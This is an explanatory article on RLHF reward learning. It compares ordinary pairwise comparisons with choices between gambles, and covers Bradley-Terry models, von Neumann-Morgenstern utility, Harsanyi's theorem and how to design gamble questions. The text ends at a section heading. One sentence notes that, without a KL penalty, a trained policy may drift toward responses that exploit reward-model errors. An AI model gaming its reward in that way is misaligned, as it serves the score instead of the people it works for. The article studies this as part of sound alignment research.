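# Eliciting Human Feedback with Gambles over Responses and Uncertain Agent Outcomes

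## Comparison-based reward learning, expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgments of their output. These people, called raters, usually see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to each response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

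In an ordinary comparison, the rater chooses between two definite responses. A rater can instead be asked to choose between getting one response for certain and taking a gamble, such as a 70% chance of an excellent response and a 30% chance of a poor one. The idea comes from decision theory, where choices between gambles are the standard way to give utility numbers a meaning beyond rank order. This matters for RLHF because the training step averages reward over possible responses, so it uses more than their rank. It also matters because the best-known argument for adding up different people's utilities, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, assumes that each person's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory.

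### From pairwise choices to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of comparison data from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The rater prefers another model's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The reward model's training data includes the prompt, the two responses and which one the rater preferred, but not by how much.

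Developers usually get from such records to scores by the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response i a strength p(i) greater than zero and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e^r(i) turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The number r(i) is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time; a gap of 1 gives the higher one a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the higher one wins, so if raters pick one response over another nine times in ten, the gap is about 2.2. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose, and a trivial correction that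 nearly everyone prefers can produce a large gap.

To build the reward model, developers add a small output layer to a trained language model so that it produces a single number. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. According to Lambert, developers most commonly train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

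In the last step the language model becomes the policy: for each prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability π(y|x). Training looks for the policy that maximises, on average over prompts,

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − τ · KL(π, π_ref).

The sum over responses is the policy's expected reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, typically the instruction-following model of the first step, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

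RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, do not use a separate reward model. When developers do fit a reward model to preferences, they still most often use the Bradley-Terry form.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a particular cold remedy. A rater ranks a detailed, correct answer first, a referral to a pharmacist second, and a confident but wrong answer last. Any three descending numbers can represent this ranking, such as 1, 0.6 and 0, or their squares, 1, 0.36 and 0. A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its values is meaningful.

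One policy might always give the referral, while another gives the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, the referral policy has the higher expected reward, 0.6 to 0.5. With the squared rewards, it has the lower expected reward, 0.36 to 0.5, although the ranking of the three responses is the same. Comparing these policies requires cardinal utility, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter.

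How much the difference matters depends on the training objective. If there is no penalty for leaving the reference model, the policy can put all its probability on the top-scoring response, so only the ranking matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) point out in *The Sign Estimator* that with the penalty, two reward functions that rank all responses identically need not yield the same policy. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, so the size of every reward gap affects the final probabilities. This optimization method is older than its use on preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it to control theory, where rewards have a clear notion of success, such as minimum energy use.

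### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get cardinal utility out of preferences alone, provided that the preferences cover lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, here over responses; a sure response is the special case with probability 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms, alongside some technical assumptions about reducing lotteries over lotteries to simple ones. Applied to the ibuprofen question, they come to this:

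- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the rater finds one at least as good as the other. Asked to compare the referral with a coin flip between the correct and the wrong answer, the rater may call them equally good but may not call them incomparable.
- Transitivity. If the rater finds the correct answer at least as good as the referral, and the referral at least as good as the wrong answer, then the rater finds the correct answer at least as good as the wrong one.
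- Independence. Mixing two lotteries in equal proportion with a third leaves the preference between them unchanged. Say the rater prefers the referral to the coin flip. Then let a fault replace either option with the same error message nine times in ten. The rater must still prefer a 10% chance of the referral to a 5% chance of the correct answer and a 5% chance of the wrong one. Allais-type choices, in which people switch as the chances shrink, violate this axiom.
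- Continuity. With the referral ranked between the other two, some gamble on the correct answer, with a small enough chance of the wrong one, beats the referral, and the referral beats some gamble in which the wrong answer is likely enough. A rater who would refuse any chance of a dangerous answer, however remote, violates continuity.

By the representation theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q if and only if

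Σ p(x) u(x) ≥ Σ q(x) u(x).

In other words, the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. The proof builds u by assigning utility 1 to the best response and 0 to the worst, and using these two responses as anchors. For any response in between, there is exactly one probability of getting the best anchor rather than the worst at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure response. That probability is the response's utility. For example, if a referral has utility 0.6, the person is indifferent between the referral and a gamble with a 60% chance of the correct answer and a 40% chance of the wrong one. Independence then lets us replace a response with its equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery. A coin flip between the referral and a fourth response with utility 0.2 becomes a single gamble with a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 chance of the best anchor. The coin flip therefore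 has utility 0.4, which is its expected utility.

The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that au + b ranks lotteries correctly by expected value for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. For example, multiplying by 20 and adding 5 turns the utilities of the correct answer, the referral and the wrong answer from 1, 0.6 and 0 into 25, 17 and 5, and the referral still has a higher expected utility than the coin flip, 17 to 15. Ratios of gaps also stay the same, since the step from referral to correct answer is two thirds of the step from wrong answer to referral on both scales. Transformations that bend the scale, such as the squaring above, don't preserve the ranking of lotteries. Calling the referral "60% as good" as the correct answer is also unjustified, because the figure would be 68% on the new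 scale.

The restriction applies only to someone who wants to take expectations. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) stress in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, the axioms concern ordinal preference, and any increasing transformation of a person's expected utility still represents the same ranking of lotteries. RLHF does take expectations, so a reward meant to represent a rater's preferences over policies has to be a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) recommends the theory for specifying rewards partly because a designer can state preferences over outcomes separately from the mechanics of the environment that produces them.

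### Harsanyi's theorem

Everything so far concerns one person. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, extended the theory to groups. In the version that Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives, the theorem has these premises:

- The group's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
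- Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys them as well. This is the individual premise.
- The group respects the Pareto condition: if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does the group, and if someone also finds p better, the group finds p better.

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the group's ranking:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

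with a positive weight for each person, and the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of U. Harsanyi's original Pareto condition was weaker and covered only cases where everyone is indifferent. Mongin (1994) states that version, in which group utility is still a weighted sum plus a constant, though universal indifference alone does not guarantee positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the result for two people dividing fruit, and their proof makes it easy to see where the individual premise is used. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let the group's utility be 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. The task is to find x, the group's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

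One coin flip gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and gives both of them coconuts on tails. A second gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry on tails. Each person faces the same chances in both flips, so by the Pareto condition the flips are equally good. If a is Ann's utility for an apple, then by the individual premise she is indifferent between the apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob has a coconut in either case, so the group must be indifferent too. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore has group utility aw, where w is the group utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has group utility sv, where s is Bob's utility for a strawberry and v is the group utility of a banana for Bob and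 a coconut for Ann. Setting the two flips equal gives 0.5x = 0.5(aw + sv), where x is the group utility of the apple for Ann and the strawberry for Bob. So x = aw + sv, a weighted sum of their utilities. If Ann did not obey expected utility, no single number a could represent the apple's value to her in every lottery, and this derivation would fail.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten does not change the group's ranking. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's premises support only a weighted sum. To justify equal weights, we would need a standard for comparing one person's gains with another's, and gambles that each person judges separately do not provide one.

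The economist Amartya Sen objected that the sum need not measure welfare at all, because vNM utilities describe how people rank lotteries and need not track how well off they are. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply with a formal argument that starts from a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare. They show that if this ranking extends to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions, the welfare numbers must themselves be vNM utilities. Greaves instead argues that "well-being" had no fully determinate scale before decision theory, so there was none that vNM utility could fail to match. Both replies require individuals who satisfy the axioms.

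### The individual premise and comparison data

In work on reward learning, Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify their target, the average of all users' utilities, but concede in a footnote that their utilities are over deterministic outcomes, whereas the theorem's are over lotteries. The same gap exists wherever developers train on ordinary comparisons. These comparisons can show that a rater violates transitivity, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but they can't test independence or continuity because every option in them is certain. Two raters could agree on every pair of responses even if one followed expected utility and the other gave small probabilities too much weight.

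A reward model can satisfy the vNM axioms even when the raters do not. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked treatment of the vNM theorem, defines a reward model that ranks lotteries by expected utility and aims to certify that the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms. Any ranking by expected utility satisfies them by construction, whatever the raters prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point to loss aversion and the misjudging of high and low probabilities as systematic ways people depart from expected utility theory. These departures matter because Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves for a broad class of preferences under uncertainty that consistent aggregation fails once individuals depart from expected utility.

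Even if raters met the premise perfectly, the usual pipeline would not produce Harsanyi's sum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that a reward model fitted to several people's comparisons is a rule for aggregating their preferences, and developers usually leave the choice of rule implicit. Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the rule goes badly wrong. In their example, 70% of users assign a response a utility of 1, relative to a default at 0, and the other 30% assign it −9. The average utility is −2, but under the Bradley-Terry model users pick the response over the default about 51% of the time, so the fitted reward is slightly positive. The strength of the minority's dislike has almost no effect because a person who already rejects a response nearly every time cannot reject it much more often.

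### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing this implicit rule with maximal lotteries, a voting rule whose name could be confused with gamble questions. The rule returns a probability distribution over responses. In the paper's example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Standard RLHF, which the paper treats as equivalent to a points system called the Borda count, favours red over blue by 7 points to 6. The maximal lottery gives blue, the majority's favourite, a probability of 1. When majority preferences form a cycle, the rule divides the probability among the options. If two of three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green and two prefer green to red, each colour gets a probability of one third.

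The rule needs only ordinary pairwise comparisons. For each pair of responses, it computes a margin, which is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. It then looks for a probability distribution over responses that does at least as well, on average margin, as every other distribution. This distribution is a lottery, but raters never judge it. In a gamble question, raters are offered a lottery as one of the options, and the data record whether they take it.

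## What choices between gambles reveal that choices between sure responses do not

Two raters judge three possible responses to a medical question: an excellent one, an adequate one and a harmful one. Both rank the responses in that order. The first rater's vNM utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0, so this rater prefers a gamble between the excellent and harmful responses to the adequate one only if the chance of the excellent response is above 90%. The second rater's utilities are 1, 0.2 and 0, so this rater prefers the gamble whenever that chance is above 20%.

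If both raters always pick the response they prefer, they answer every ordinary comparison the same way, so training a reward model on either rater's answers produces the same rewards. But the raters disagree about policies. Suppose one policy always gives the adequate response, and another gives the excellent response 70% of the time and the harmful one 30% of the time. The mixed policy has an expected utility of 0.7 for both raters. The first rater prefers the reliable policy because its utility for that rater is 0.9, while the second prefers the mixed policy because the reliable one has a utility of only 0.2 for them.

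A gamble can distinguish the two raters. Each chooses between the adequate response for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the excellent response and a 30% chance of the harmful one. The first rater refuses the gamble, so the adequate response has a utility of at least 0.7 for this rater. The second rater takes the gamble, so the adequate response has a utility of at most 0.7 for that rater. Repeating the question with other probabilities narrows the range.

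These utilities describe which risks a rater accepts, but not necessarily how strongly the rater feels about each improvement. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, distinguish a ranking of lotteries from judgments such as "I prefer w to x more than I prefer y to z". The first rater might put the adequate response at 0.9 because the excellent one seems only slightly better, or because the rater hates to gamble on a harmful answer. The reason doesn't matter for choosing between policies, since a policy that mixes responses is itself a lottery.

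### What each kind of data determines about a reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much of a reward function each kind of data can determine if the amount of data is unlimited. They consider an agent that moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step. A series of steps is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. For each kind of data, they look for all the changes to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged. More data of the same kind cannot rule out any of these changes. In the simplest case, a chatbot gives one response and stops, so the response is the whole trajectory and its reward is the return.

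Suppose first that the rater compares trajectories without error, always choosing the one with the higher return, so that the data give only an ordering. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes this ordering. If the rater compares trajectory fragments of any length, any change to the rewards that preserves the ordering must also keep the individual rewards in order and leave zero rewards at zero, except for steps that cannot happen. How much the rewards can still vary depends on the environment. In some environments, the ordering determines them completely, apart from their unit. This can happen because returns are sums. For example, a rater who prefers one step of A to two steps of B shows that A's reward is more than twice B's. When a chatbot gives a single response, there are no sums to compare, so error-free comparisons cannot distinguish rewards of 1, 0.9 and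 0 for three responses from rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0.

Next suppose that the rater makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the returns are close. Skalse and colleagues use the Boltzmann form, in which the rater prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β is a known number that sets how reliably the rater chooses. This is the Bradley-Terry model with returns multiplied by β. Comparisons of fragments now determine the reward of every possible step exactly, since the rater can even compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Comparisons of whole trajectories determine their returns up to one added constant. The rewards of individual steps keep a little more freedom, because a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor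 and Φ is any function of the state that has the same value k at every starting state. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, and every return simply falls by k.

Finally, suppose the rater ranks lotteries over whole trajectories by expected return. By the uniqueness result for vNM utility, applied to rewards, these preferences determine the returns up to an added constant and a positive multiple, which is enough to tell the two raters apart.

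In theory, then, noisy choices between sure responses contain more information than error-free ones. They even contain slightly more than choices between gambles, because they also fix the unit of utility. A developer who could rely on Boltzmann noise would therefore not need gambles.

### Why the form of the noise matters

Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, so they don't show how often a rater would choose each one. A reward model has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs.

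Even exact choice frequencies would not settle how far apart the responses are in value. Suppose a rater picks the excellent response over the adequate one 73% of the time, the adequate one over the harmful one 88% of the time, and the excellent one over the harmful one 95% of the time. The log odds are about 1, 2 and 3. The Bradley-Terry model treats these as reward gaps, which puts the adequate response two thirds of the way from harmful to excellent. Normally distributed errors would put it at 0.66, so the shape of the noise makes little difference here. The result depends more on the assumption that the noise is equally large for every pair.

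Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption. In Xing's model, the log odds for a pair are the difference in reward multiplied by a number that reflects how much attention the rater gives to that difference. A low multiplier means that the difference is hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both of the raters above could then produce the same frequencies:

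| Comparison | Log odds | Multiplier if utilities are 1, 0.9, 0 | Multiplier if utilities are 1, 0.2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent over adequate | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Adequate over harmful | 2 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Excellent over harmful | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Xing proves that if the multiplier may differ from pair to pair, any rewards in the right order fit the same choice frequencies. A split near 50–50 may mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that raters missed a large difference. Xing also allows for default tendencies, such as favouring one response for its format. If these tendencies may also differ from pair to pair, any rewards fit the frequencies, including rewards in the wrong order.

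The frequencies allow a partial check, because a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce them exactly only if the log odds add up around every cycle of comparisons. The frequencies in the table pass, since 1 + 2 = 3, but they still fit both raters. Real data can fail the check. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, Xing finds cyclic patterns too large to be sampling noise. Developers can still fit the model to such data, but the result may be misleading. In one of Xing's examples, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority favours the better response in every pair, but the fitted model ranks B above A.

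Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases the fitting procedure finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed frequencies, weighting each pair by how often it appears. The size of a reward gap can therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare. The paper also describes a case in which the model fits perfectly because the developer draws the winning responses from a "good" generator and the losing ones, independently, from a "bad" generator. The reward for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. This number need not be related to the risks that any rater would accept.

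Pooling answers from different people also makes preferences harder to infer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that repeated Bradley-Terry choices by a single user would reveal that user's utilities, up to a constant. But if 73% of choices favor one response and each choice may come from a different user, either everyone could moderately prefer that response to the same degree or 73% of users could firmly prefer it.

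Economists face the same problem. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time will tell* that no one can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. They show that response-time data can replace these assumptions, under a condition that standard models of choice satisfy.

Raters also make mistakes about gambles. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) models these mistakes as an error added to expected utility, and cites evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent only about 75–85% of the time. But a developer can vary the probability of the best response until the rater takes the gamble half the time, then infer the utility from that probability. If mistakes are equally likely in either direction at that point, their exact distribution doesn't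 affect the result. A general reluctance to gamble would affect it, so developers using this method need to check for one.

The form of the noise also matters for Aouad and colleagues, who apply Harsanyi's theorem to utilities over sure outcomes. Their sign estimator changes the reward model's loss so that it depends only on whether the model predicts the right winner. If people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the method recovers the order of the average utilities. In their model, the consistency of a person's choices determines the size of each utility gap. The rater with log odds of 1, 2 and 3 would therefore be averaged in with a utility of two thirds for the adequate response, even if the rater's answers to gamble questions implied 0.9 or 0.2. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up the utilities from gambles, but it supports adding up utilities inferred from consistency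 only if they match those from gambles apart from zero and unit.

### Trade-offs between prompts

So far the responses have all answered one prompt. A developer trains a model on many prompts, and improving its responses to one may worsen its responses to another. Whitfill and Slocum treat a language model as a rule that assigns each prompt a lottery over responses, and assume that the developer's preferences between whole models satisfy the vNM axioms. They then prove that no algorithm can guarantee finding the developer's favourite feasible model if it learns only which response is better in each comparison.

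The proof uses two feasible models that differ on two prompts, with each model doing better on one of them. Two developers can agree about the responses to every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that each prefers a different model. Because their comparison data are identical, an algorithm must return the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model.

For example, one prompt might ask for medical advice and the other for help with a letter. Model A gives correct advice and writes a clumsy letter, while model B gives wrong advice and writes an elegant letter. Both developers prefer correct advice to wrong advice and elegant letters to clumsy ones. But if the first developer gives the medical prompt a weight of 100 and the letter a weight of 1, model A wins by 100 to 1, and if the second gives them weights of 1 and 2, model B wins by 2 to 1.

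The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible preference, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training picks the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum found that training does make trade-offs of this kind. They tracked 100 validation examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

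### Gambles within and across prompts

Gambles over responses to a single prompt don't provide the missing information. In Whitfill and Slocum's definitions, a preference within a prompt already covers lotteries over responses, so the two developers in the proof, who share the same preferences within each prompt, also rank these lotteries the same way. For example, either both would choose a 60% chance of correct advice over a certain but vague answer, or both would refuse it. The impossibility result therefore holds even for an algorithm that gets unlimited answers to questions about gambles, as long as every gamble stays within one prompt.

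The utilities show what is missing. Under the vNM axioms, the developer ranks models by

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y),

where the sum covers all prompts x and responses y. We can write each reward as

r(x, y) = w(x) u(x, y) + b(x),

where u(x, y) is 0 for the worst response to prompt x and 1 for the best. Gambles within the prompt determine u. The constant b(x) adds the same amount to every model's total, so it has no effect on the ranking. The weight w(x) does affect the ranking of models, but it cannot affect a choice between two lotteries over responses to the same prompt, because it multiplies both sides.

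Whitfill and Slocum prove that a full set of preferences between models determines the rewards up to one positive multiple shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. If the preferences are only between gambles within each prompt, the multiple can also differ from prompt to prompt, so with 1,000 prompts, 999 relative weights remain unknown.

A gamble across prompts can determine these weights. Suppose a rater starts with wrong medical advice and a clumsy letter. The rater can either have an elegant letter for certain or take a gamble that corrects the medical advice with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The sure option adds w(letter) and the gamble adds p × w(medical). The first developer is indifferent at p = 0.01, which is the ratio of the two weights. The second developer prefers the elegant letter even when p = 1, so we instead offer this developer a choice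 between correct advice for certain and an elegant letter with probability p. This developer is indifferent at p = 0.5.

Some of this information is available without gambles. A rater who chooses directly between model A and model B shows which prompt has the larger weight, and Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to compare pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. If each prompt has responses of many different qualities, sure comparisons across prompts can narrow down the ratio of the weights further. A gamble needs only two responses to each prompt, because the developer can set the probability to any value. Whitfill and Slocum instead use money as the common scale, asking how much raters would pay for each improvement. They suggest lottery choices for future work. Their theorem implies that such lotteries would need to cover more than one prompt, unless something else links the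 prompts.

No developer could ask about every pair of prompts, so a reward model would have to generalise from a sample. *ResponseRank* (2025), which describes a method for learning the strength of preferences, cautions that learned utilities can be meaningfully compared across items or features only if similar training comparisons connect them. Ordinary preference data contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts.

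A standard reward model still assigns weights to prompts, and under the Bradley-Terry model these weights depend on how consistently raters choose. Suppose raters choose a response without a spelling mistake 99% of the time, but choose correct medical advice only 60% of the time because the error in the alternative is hard to spot. The reward gap is 4.6 for the spelling and 0.4 for the medical advice. If the two prompts are equally common, training gives the spelling correction about eleven times as much weight.

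### When the extra information changes the policy

If a model can give the best response to every prompt every time, none of these numbers matter, because the order of the responses is enough to find a policy that does so. Both raters at the start of this section would always want the excellent response, and both developers would want correct advice and an elegant letter.

Limited capacity is one reason a model may fall short of this. In Whitfill and Slocum's proof, neither feasible model is best on both prompts, so the developer has to accept a worse result on at least one. Which model is better then depends on how the prompts are weighted against each other. Gambles within a prompt help to determine, for instance, whether better answers most of the time justify a small chance of a harmful one.

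The penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect. In an example from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a user assigns a utility of 1 to one response and 2 to another, and the reward model matches these utilities exactly. The trained policy still gives the worse response 77% of the time because the reference model favours it. If the penalty strength τ is 1, this corresponds to a reference model that gave the worse response 90% of the time. If the utilities were 1 and 4 instead, the user would rank the responses the same way, but the same training would reduce the worse response's share to 31%.

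Lottery preferences don't determine the unit of utility, but this matters little here because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving τ, which the developer has to choose anyway. For rewards that are linear in a response's features, Aouad and colleagues use the same fact to show that recovering the direction of the average utility is enough to determine the whole family of policies as τ varies. But if each prompt has its own arbitrary unit, a single τ arbitrarily holds the policy close to the reference model on some prompts and lets it move far on others. Gambles can correct this only if they span prompts.

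Aouad and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for rewards that agree only on the ranking of responses. If the reference model already gives better responses higher probability, the trained policies will rank the responses alike, though the probabilities may differ. Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility can be lost when users disagree, using the ratio of the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average the trained policy achieves. Without a limit on distance from the reference model, the worst-case ratio for RLHF grows at most with the square of β, which here measures how sharply each user's choices respond to differences in utility. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in β.

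Uncertain outcomes make cardinal information necessary even for a policy with no penalty and unlimited capacity. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because an ordering of outcomes is not enough when actions have random results. Suppose an AI agent repairing a database has one action that reliably gives an adequate result and another that gives an excellent result 70% of the time and destroys data the other 30%. If no action guarantees the excellent result, the agent faces the same choice as the two raters, and their shared ranking of the three outcomes doesn't determine which action it should take.

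## Writing a gamble question about responses

A developer writing a gamble question has to decide what happens to the response the gamble selects, which responses serve as anchors, what to ask, which probabilities to use, and how to show those probabilities. Each decision can change the utility that the answers imply.

### What happens after the draw

Someone has to receive the winning response. Feige and Tennenholtz's *Responsive Lotteries* uses the example of a lottery over airline seats. If the utilities are supposed to describe sitting in a seat, the passenger must get the winning seat. A rater usually judges responses to someone else's question, so the natural wording is that a computer will draw one response and send it to the user who asked. The rater's answers then show which risks the rater would take on that user's behalf. The user might accept different risks, and adding up raters'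 utilities is not the same as adding up users' utilities.

The question also has to describe the consequences. Even when the response is certain, its outcome is not, because the user may ignore bad advice or check it elsewhere. If the question doesn't specify what the user will do, two raters who care equally about the user's health may answer differently because only one expects the user to check. Specifying it removes this difference, but the utilities then apply only to the stated case.

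Raters also need to know how many draws there will be. Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, asked people about toolbars that suggest text formatting in PowerPoint, and described the gamble as repeated use of a system that shows the best toolbar in some percentage of cases and the worst in the rest. Describing repeated use is reasonable for a toolbar, but it can change the rater's answer when one failure affects everything after it. If each reply has a 30% chance of being harmful, a user who asks ten questions has a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. If one such reply would destroy the user's trust, a rater might accept a gamble with a single draw but refuse one with ten.

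Raters may also worry about the system's reputation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, note that any chance of offensive output may make a commercial system unusable. Someone who prefers one inoffensive system to another may become indifferent between them if both have the same small chance of producing offensive text, which violates the independence axiom. The question writer can avoid this by specifying that only one reply to one user is at stake. The developer must then account for reputational damage separately, because the rewards will not include it.

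### Choosing the anchors

A response about as bad as the model might plausibly give is a safer worst anchor than a disastrous one. A disastrous anchor, such as a fatal error, ensures that no response falls below its utility of 0, but almost every ordinary response will then have a utility close to 1, and raters will have to distinguish a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* also suggests that people might appear less averse to risk in medical gambles if the worst outcome were death in a week than if it were immediate death.

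Some responses may still fall outside the anchors. If a rater prefers response x to the best anchor, no gamble between the anchors will match it. The developer can instead ask what probability q would make a gamble that gives x with probability q, and the worst anchor otherwise, as good as getting the best anchor for certain. Then 1 = q × u(x), so u(x) = 1/q, and an answer of 80% gives x a utility of 1.25. If x is below the worst anchor, the rater gives the q that makes a gamble between the best anchor, with probability q, and x as good as getting the worst anchor for certain. Then u(x) = −q / (1 − q), which is −0.25 if q is 20%.

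Averaging over raters raises a different problem. Boutilier (2003) shows that decisions based on an average over several possible utility functions depend on how each function is represented. The two raters from the previous section gave the adequate response utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55. A policy that gives the excellent response 70% of the time and the harmful one 30% averages 0.7, so it ranks above the reliable policy. Multiplying the first rater's utilities by ten leaves that rater's preferences unchanged, but the adequate response now averages 4.6 and the mixed policy 3.85, so the reliable policy ranks higher.

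According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, Boutilier proved that the average is meaningful under a condition called extremum equivalence, together with continuity. The condition has two parts:

- All raters agree on which outcome is best and which is worst.
- All raters give the best outcome the same utility and the worst outcome the same lower utility.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that machine translation might have best and worst anchors that all raters agree on, because a developer can show every rater a correct and an incorrect reference translation. Open-ended tasks rarely have such anchors. When the task is to write a poem, one rater may like a strict sonnet best and free verse least, while another has the opposite preference. If the sonnet is the best anchor and free verse the worst for everyone, the second rater prefers the "worst" anchor. If each rater instead picks their own anchors,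 their scales have no outcomes in common.

Even in translation, only the first part of the condition is a fact about the raters. The developer imposes the second part by assigning the numbers 1 and 0 to the two anchors. A rater who depends on the translation for a court case may care far more about the difference between the anchors than one reading a menu, but gambles between the anchors cannot show this. By fixing the numbers, the developer in effect chooses the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

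Each prompt normally needs its own anchors and so has its own scale. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) solves a similar problem for products with many attributes. Most of its questions concern a small group of attributes and use local anchors. For each group, it then asks about two complete products, one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, while all other attributes stay at a reference level. These questions place the local anchors on a common scale. If the two products have utilities of 0.5 and 0.1, a local utility of 0.6 becomes 0.1 + 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.34.

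With prompts in place of groups, this would take at most two extra utilities per prompt, or one if the reference level is the worst response to every prompt. The same researchers had already concluded in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2005) that a common scale requires some questions about complete outcomes. These questions should vary only a few things at once, because people have trouble comparing outcomes with more than five or six attributes.

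### Question formats and their equations

B is the best anchor, W is the worst, and x is the response whose utility the developer wants to measure. Under expected utility, the four main formats give the following results.

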